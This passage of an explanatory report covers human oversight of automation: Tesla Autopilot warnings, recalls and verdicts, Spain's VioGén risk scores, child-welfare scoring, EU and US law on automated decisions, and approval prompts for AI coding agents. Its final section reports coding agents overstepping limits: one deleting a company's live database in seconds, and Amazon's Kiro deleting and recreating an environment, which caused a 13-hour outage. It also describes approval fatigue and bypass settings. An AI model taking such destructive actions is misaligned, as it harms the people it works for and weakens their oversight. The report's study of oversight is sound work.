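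Between the first week and the fourth, initial warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to a louder stage fell by 64%. IIHS reports that drivers typically responded in about three seconds. As the month went on, they also spent more time around the warnings looking away and doing other things, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of them continued until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of those 16.

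A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive, even though they had learned how long they could look away. But the results show that warnings can change behaviour quickly, so a warning tied to the driver's gaze might teach a better habit. Few systems monitored drivers effectively at the time. According to Motor1's *IIHS*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated 14 systems for driver monitoring and gave nearly all of them "poor".

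### The recall and the Benavides verdict

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash. The inquiry covered 43,781 cars and ended without a recall. In a later investigation, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, which led Tesla to recall about two million cars in the United States in December 2023. Tesla's software update made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver, but did not restrict Autosteer to limited-access roads.

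In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened a review of the recall. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who want fewer interruptions are the most likely to decline such a setting, so the drivers who use an optional safeguard are those who need it least.

Tesla had also been under pressure to interrupt drivers less. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) describes a Twitter exchange in which someone proposed ending the hands-on-wheel alerts for people with more than 10,000 miles of experience. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. Groups A and B in the Volvo study became more distracted with experience, whereas the proposal assumes that experience makes drivers safer supervisors.

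The leading court case concerns a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed.

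In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Under the verdict, a driver and a manufacturer can share responsibility, whereas Tesla had told the NTSB that the choice of where to use Autopilot was the driver's alone.

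In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could hear them. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports a settlement over a 2023 death in Arizona. In September 2026 Tesla settled another case, over a Model S on Autopilot that drove into a fire engine in California. A confidential settlement compensates a family but does not establish how far the design was responsible.

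### Supervised self-driving and product names

Full Self-Driving is a more capable Tesla system that also works on city streets. Tesla's website says it works under the driver's supervision, so it is still a Level 2 system despite its name. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of about 2.88 million cars with the system. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026) attributes the investigation to 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

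Supervising the system is harder on city streets than on motorways because traffic lights, pedestrians and oncoming vehicles leave the driver less time to correct a mistake. A rule confining the system to limited-access roads would avoid most of these situations, but it would also exclude much of what Tesla is selling.

Names may affect what drivers expect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some drivers expect the car to drive itself, citing research on naming and advertising. In the California fire-engine case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla is also fighting class actions by buyers over its "self-driving" claims. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument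 that nobody has proved every buyer in the group saw the disputed statement on its website.

A more modest name would probably not prevent over-reliance by itself. Volvo called its system Pilot Assist, and many drivers in the IIHS study became distracted despite about 90 minutes of individual training. The man who died at Mountain View knew Autopilot's limits from experience. A name is more likely to affect who buys a system and what they first try with it than how closely they watch it after a month without trouble.

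### Whether supervised driving is safer

Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that Tesla says Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than human drivers, and that US senators have asked for proof. Supervised automation could well prevent crashes, because it doesn't get tired and can brake when a driver is looking elsewhere. A collection of fatal crashes can't refute Tesla's figure, because it doesn't show how many crashes the system prevented.

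A fair comparison of crash rates has to account for the type of road. According to Reagan and colleagues, limited-access roads carry about a third of the miles that Americans drive. If people crashed once per million miles on those roads and four times per million elsewhere, the overall rate would be three per million. A system that drivers used only on limited-access roads would then appear three times safer than the average driver, even if it had no effect on safety. Full Self-Driving also operates on city streets, which reduces this distortion, but drivers can still avoid using it in heavy rain or at junctions they distrust.

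The comparison also needs similar cars and drivers. A new Tesla has automatic emergency braking whether or not Full Self-Driving is on, while the average American car is older and may not have it. The definition of a crash must be the same on both sides. Crashes just after the driver takes over must count against the system, since otherwise a failure that the driver notices too late would be recorded as human error. The most convincing test would make the feature available to a random half of willing owners and compare all crashes in both groups, including those with the feature switched off.

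Even an accurate crash rate would measure the car and the driver supervising it together. Suppose the system makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 100,000 miles, and drivers catch 98% of these mistakes, leaving one crash every 5 million miles. If drivers relax and catch only 90%, there is one every million miles, though the software hasn't changed. A low crash rate with supervision therefore can't justify removing the supervision, and a rate measured among new, careful users may rise as they relax.

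Individual crashes should be interpreted with the same caution. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), the car was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB then found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

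Outsiders often can't tell what part the system and the driver each played in a crash, because Tesla holds most of the data. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports a crash in New Jersey that killed a man in another vehicle. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla had redacted the information. Without the steering, pedal and warning records, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system steered across the median, the driver did, or the driver failed to correct the system. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB had asked for a standard set of retrievable data so that independent investigators could settle such questions.

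## Risk scores, medical software and the legal line between advice and decision

An official who receives a computer's recommendation must accept or change it, and the computer can log the choice, whereas a driver who stops watching the road usually leaves no record unless the car crashes. The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that the responsible person rejects or changes. Careful officials with a good system would change few of its recommendations, so a low rate does not prove that officials have stopped deciding for themselves, although critics often cite it as proof.

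### How Spanish police use VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner will be attacked again. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, consults other sources where possible and fills in a form about risk factors, such as whether the man used a weapon or has become more threatening. The program adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide.

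Officers keep the risk level VioGén assigns in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which took the figure from a 2014 publication. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's investigation. It's unclear whether the officials had counted again or were repeating the older number.

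Eticas may be right to conclude that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their judgement to the system, but the 95% figure is weak evidence for this, partly because the score already includes the officer's judgement. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), by a University of Valencia team, reports interviews with two police officers and the head of a forensic unit. All three said that practically every item on the form requires the officer to make a judgement first, for example about whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who accepts the resulting level is partly agreeing with their own answers. This also makes the officer's approval a poor independent check, since the score will reflect anything they misunderstood in the interview.

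Officers also have few errors to correct in the lowest category, at least over a short period. Martínez Garay's team reanalysed a study of 407 cases, in which VioGén had rated 211 women as having no appreciable risk. Only three of them made a new complaint within three months, so an officer who identified those three in advance would have changed 1.4% of these ratings. But some women may not have reported further attacks, and across all 407 cases new complaints rose from 20 at three months to 49 at six.

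The rules also keep some disagreement from being recorded as an override. The current version, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). Its protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), leaves the final decision to the officer, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. However, a later clause allows officers only to raise the risk level, as in the earlier version, so an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot record an override. Officers may also complete the form again within 72 hours, before they send the file to the court. If they change an answer and this changes the level, the outcome changes without an override.

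### When the score decides

Other evidence suggests that VioGén sometimes determines what the police do. Each risk level carries protective measures that they must apply immediately. Officers can add others, but doing so takes time and staff. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites a researcher's observation that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures.

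In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She obtained a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it and killed her seven weeks after the assessment. Her brother-in-law says he asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because of the low score. The police had not interviewed the neighbours or the staff at her children's school, some of whom had seen signs of trouble. A higher score or a fuller investigation might have brought her more protection.

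In an earlier case, near Seville in 2016, Stefany González Escarraman's husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and to protect her.

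VioGén was built mainly to help the police allocate protection, and accuracy that is adequate for that may not be adequate in court. In the study of 407 cases, 196 women were rated above the lowest level, and 17 of them (8.7%) made a new complaint within three months. Police patrols may have prevented further attacks on some of the women, so 8.7% probably understates the danger they faced. Police can reasonably protect all 196, because an unnecessary patrol does little harm. Martínez Garay's team warns that a court should be more careful about restricting a man's rights on the same evidence.

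The New York Times also found that, of 98 women whose killings a judicial agency had reviewed, 55 had received one of the two lowest ratings. The ratings still seem to have had some predictive value, because Eticas' figures for 2021 put 87% of active cases at those two levels, compared with 56% of the women who were killed. These figures imply that the rate of killings was about five times as high at the upper levels as at the lower ones. The comparison is rough because the killings cover more than a decade in which the form and the mix of ratings changed. The ministry adds that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

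Most of the women who were killed had low ratings because low ratings are common. Protecting them would require either a better way to tell them apart from tens of thousands of other women or enough police to protect everyone. A higher override rate would help only if officers raised the ratings in the right cases. The new protocol abolished the "no appreciable risk" level, so the lowest rating no longer suggests that a woman is as safe as anyone else.

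### What an override rate can show

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong and how well people tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that people change and *f* the share of right ones that they change, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Very different offices can therefore have the same rate. In the table, each office receives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and changes 50.

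| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones changed | Right ones changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything well | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks some cases | 100 | 32 | 18 | 86 |
| Changes 5% at random | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

All three offices override 5% of recommendations. The first corrects every error, while the third makes more errors than the computer would make alone. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know whether people change wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

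A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to make roughly this comparison. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 a program has scored most reports from 1 to 20. It calculates one score for the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from the home and another for the chance that someone will report the family again, and shows the higher of the two. If the removal score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

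For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program calculated scores as if parts of a family's record did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff had changed their decisions after the program was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

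The staff had also heard the caller's account and could open the same records that the program was supposed to read. They may not have known that anything was broken. Someone who considers both the call and the score will depart from a wrong score more often than from a correct one, which is a useful check even if they never suspect a fault.

The study doesn't show how staff would handle large errors, because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. It is also limited because the fault affected particular kinds of records, not a random selection of families. Even a correctly calculated score doesn't necessarily indicate the right decision, since it predicts later events and doesn't directly measure whether the present report justifies an investigation.

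People's changes to recommendations can matter even when the program works correctly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises research in the same county that found staff's decisions were less racially disparate than the program's recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the program did not significantly change disparities. These findings are compatible because the first compares staff's decisions with the program's recommendations, while the second compares decisions before and after the program was introduced.

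Staff may also give a score very little weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of maltreatment (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a new risk score. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the program gave too much weight to old records or lacked information about the family's circumstances.

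This could be under-reliance or good judgement, since even among children with the top score, only 35% were expected to be removed from home within two years. The recordings were made soon after the score was introduced, and the teams knew they were being filmed. Drivers in the Volvo study were also cautious with their new system at first. Still, the two American studies show that staff do not automatically defer to a score, and give some reason to think that discussing a case or having direct access to the evidence helps.

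### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law treats advice and decisions differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from making decisions about people solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

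Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so any organisation could avoid it if a clerk's signature counted as human involvement. European data protection authorities therefore advised in 2017 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to the case of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in the process was little more than symbolic.

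The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay their debts and sells the score to lenders. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low.

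The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection. SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This test depends on how lenders use the score, so neither SCHUFA's description of it as advice nor the lender's formal power to ignore it settled the matter. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and advice when another does. This reflects actual practice, but it makes the credit agency responsible for habits it may not be able to observe. An agency could ask its customers to declare that they don't rely heavily on the score, but the declaration wouldn't establish how they use it without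 an examination of their lending records.

The Court did not say how low an override rate must be to count as "drawing strongly" on a score. No single percentage would settle this, as the three offices in the table show. A bank that rejects 99% of low-scoring applicants after carefully reviewing each one may simply have a good score. Better evidence would include how long staff spend on each file, whether they look at anything besides the score, and what they do when the score contains a known error.

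The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has suggested a stricter approach. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process as equivalent to an automated one if a person accepts an output mainly because it came from a machine. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it proposes that the organisation presume the process is automated and organise its oversight accordingly. This is practical advice and expressly not an interpretation of the law. The researchers Ruschemeier and Hondrich, cited in Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), also consider the legal division between automated and human decisions too simple.

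In February 2025 the Court clarified what a person can learn about an automated decision. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests. Such an explanation lets the applicant spot mistakes that the company's staff never looked for.

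In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The draft would make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. It keeps the word "solely", so it would not remove the problem that the SCHUFA ruling addressed. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. The United Kingdom has already replaced its own version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the test is again how the decision is made in practice.

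A separate EU directive covers police work, so the SCHUFA ruling does not apply directly to VioGén. Article 11 of that directive similarly restricts solely automated decisions. Spanish officers are allowed to raise a risk level but not lower it, and the protective measures follow automatically from the level. The power to raise it counts in favour of real human involvement, but a court that looked at actual use would have to decide whether that power is meaningful if officers rarely have time to use it.

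### When American medical software counts as advice

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical software if it counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, if it meets four conditions.

- It must not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
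- It must display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It must support or make recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It must enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes the mammography software discussed earlier, even if a radiologist is free to disagree with its marks. The third excludes software that acts without a professional, so the exemption would not cover a program that issues prescriptions by itself, as in Utah's pilots. The fourth condition is the closest American equivalent to the line between advice and decision. A program that recommends a drug could meet it if it also shows the guideline, the patient's relevant test results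 and any missing data, but not if it displays only the drug's name.

This test depends on intended use. The FDA can consider the software's design as well as its label, so a disclaimer doesn't satisfy the fourth condition if the software gives the doctor nothing to review. But the condition requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they do so. Under the FDA's general rules on intended use, a maker's knowledge that doctors use a product in an unapproved way does not by itself change the product's intended use. The software could therefore remain exempt even if every doctor in a hospital accepted its recommendations without review. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, that behaviour would be the main evidence that the software was making the decisions.

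The FDA has tried to account for over-reliance by limiting which software designs are exempt from its device requirements. In its September 2022 guidance, it said people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer or that they use under time pressure. It therefore treated software for urgent decisions, and software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, as outside the exemption. In January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance and relaxed its position on single recommendations. It said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

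One argument for the change is that a program that has to add unsuitable options to avoid regulation wastes a doctor's time and may cause mistakes. But a doctor who sees only one option has less reason to compare alternatives. The program's maker also decides that only one option is appropriate, which is a judgement the doctor is supposed to check.

It is also uncertain how much explanations help. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that they reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to scrutinise the answer. The physicians who received language-model suggestions with planted errors could read the suggestions in full, and many still reasoned less accurately. A recommendation can therefore formally satisfy the fourth condition and still take too much work to check during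 an appointment.

### Preparatory tasks and automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and police assessments of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category when it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

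A system can qualify for the exemption if it only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents or indexing case files. It can also qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment. But a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or financial reliability, so the maker of a credit score can't avoid the rules by calling the score preparation for a banker's decision.

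Article 6 mainly concerns intended use. The provider, usually the developer, assesses the system before putting it on the market and must document its reasons for claiming the exemption. The regulator can challenge that assessment. Suppose a benefits office buys software to summarise applications, and its staff begin to decide cases from the summaries alone. The software may have qualified as preparatory when the office bought it, but it now materially influences the outcome. Article 6 does not require anyone to measure whether this has happened, so the software could keep its exemption after staff stop using it in the way that justified it.

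Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, both in their intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system operates.

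Together, these articles cover intended use and some actual use. Covering foreseeable misuse improves on Tesla's position that drivers alone decide where to use Autopilot. But awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since teaching Skitka's students about it reduced only one of their two kinds of error. An organisation could train its staff, document their authority to override the system and still not know whether they catch its errors. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, has criticised oversight rules more broadly for giving people a task they may be unable to do.

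Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 14 and 26 apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank or benefits office therefore cannot safely rely on the original date to determine its current duties. The GDPR already applies, so a lender that draws strongly on an automated score is subject to Article 22 now.

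The Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. One of them bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool's legality can therefore depend on whether the officer assessed the facts or only adopted the profile.

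VioGén may fall outside the Act. According to the Spanish protocol, VioGén-2 does not learn from its results or adjust its own cut-offs, and Martínez Garay's team argues that such a system does not meet the Act's definition of AI. That is debatable, because the definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, which suggests that adapting is optional. Even if VioGén counts as high-risk AI, the 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply.

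## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a day, whereas a police officer using VioGén assesses one woman's case at a time. The companies that make these agents log the decisions, so they can measure how often people approve, and some have published the results.

### How an agent asks for permission

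A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using the internet. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe how it works. The model chooses the next step, such as running a project's tests. The surrounding program, called the harness, checks that its rules allow the step, then passes it to the operating system. The harness returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another tool. Nothing changes on the disk until the harness runs a tool, so an approval prompt just before then can still prevent the action.

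Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer carries out its choice only if the person approves. Developers can also write rules that approve some commands in advance, or turn the prompts off. The agent then acts without asking, at about level 7.

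The approval prompt protects against harm that a review of the finished code may miss. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

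Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving to monitoring. New users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Other research offers some support. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and found that they kept control of the software's design when they used agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of 203 developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

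The same figures could mean that oversight gets weaker. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. That may be reasonable if most turns need no correction. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

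An interruption can also come too late. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that an agent took about nine seconds to delete all the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company later recovered the data. Someone watching the screen can redirect an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but can hardly read and stop a command that finishes in seconds. Interrupting more often therefore doesn't make up for requiring fewer approvals when a single command can do lasting damage.

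It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to choose the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

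Anthropic found a similar pattern in its API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise complex tasks the least closely, even though mistakes are hardest to spot in them.

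Anthropic concluded from these results that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Whether the conclusion is right depends on how people respond to approval prompts.

### Rejecting plans and approving commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

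Amazon found almost the same rate for its own coding agent, Kiro. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed one week of use of the command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they refused about one in 220 of all Kiro's actions.

As with VioGén, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, developers who caught every dangerous command would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than developers who caught none.

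Claude Code can also propose a plan and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't accept everything the agent suggests. A plan is probably easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task, and users can compare it with what they wanted. A single command may make little sense to someone who doesn't know what came before it.

Developers also seem to care most about mistakes that a plan can reveal. When Wu and colleagues asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

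However, users may reject a plan just to get a better one, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers people catch. The agent also chooses most of its commands after the user approves the plan, so a developer who reviews only plans keeps control of what the agent builds but can't rule out a harmful command along the way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that tools let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. A "no" button alone doesn't show whether the developer objects to the command or to its purpose.

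Many developers also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every command that begins with the name of a programming tool such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, this is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts bypassed, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with all approvals turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among users of OpenAI's agent, Codex. The approval rates leave out the actions these settings let through without a prompt, so they understate how much the agents do unchecked.

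### What developers say they check

In an independent survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Both percentages include anyone who was lax about even one type, so they are higher than the figures for individual types, which ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even so, careful code review seems to be a poor guide to how closely someone checks commands.

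Knowing about the risks was not associated with more careful approval either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might have both heard of more incidents and approved more freely. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. But developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

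These answers came from volunteers, and the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, hurried and suspicious ones. The survey can show which habits go together, but not how common they are among developers in general.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

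About three quarters (76.6%) said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges. If they do, routine approvals matter much less, because they are saving their attention for requests that could do harm. This strategy is sensible, but it works only if they notice the dangerous requests.

### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025 a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing business, was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's account of a Financial Times report, engineers had allowed the coding agent Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem and had not intervened.

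Amazon blamed user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the disruption extremely limited because it affected one service, a cost-tracking tool for customers, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. According to the newspaper's *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

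The two accounts are compatible. Overly broad access is dangerous whoever uses it, and Amazon could have prevented the deletion by restricting access. But a company that gives an engineer broad access usually assumes that the engineer will think about each command before typing it. That assumption no longer holds when an agent has the same access and nobody reviews its commands, as happened here.

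### One dangerous command among the prompts

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

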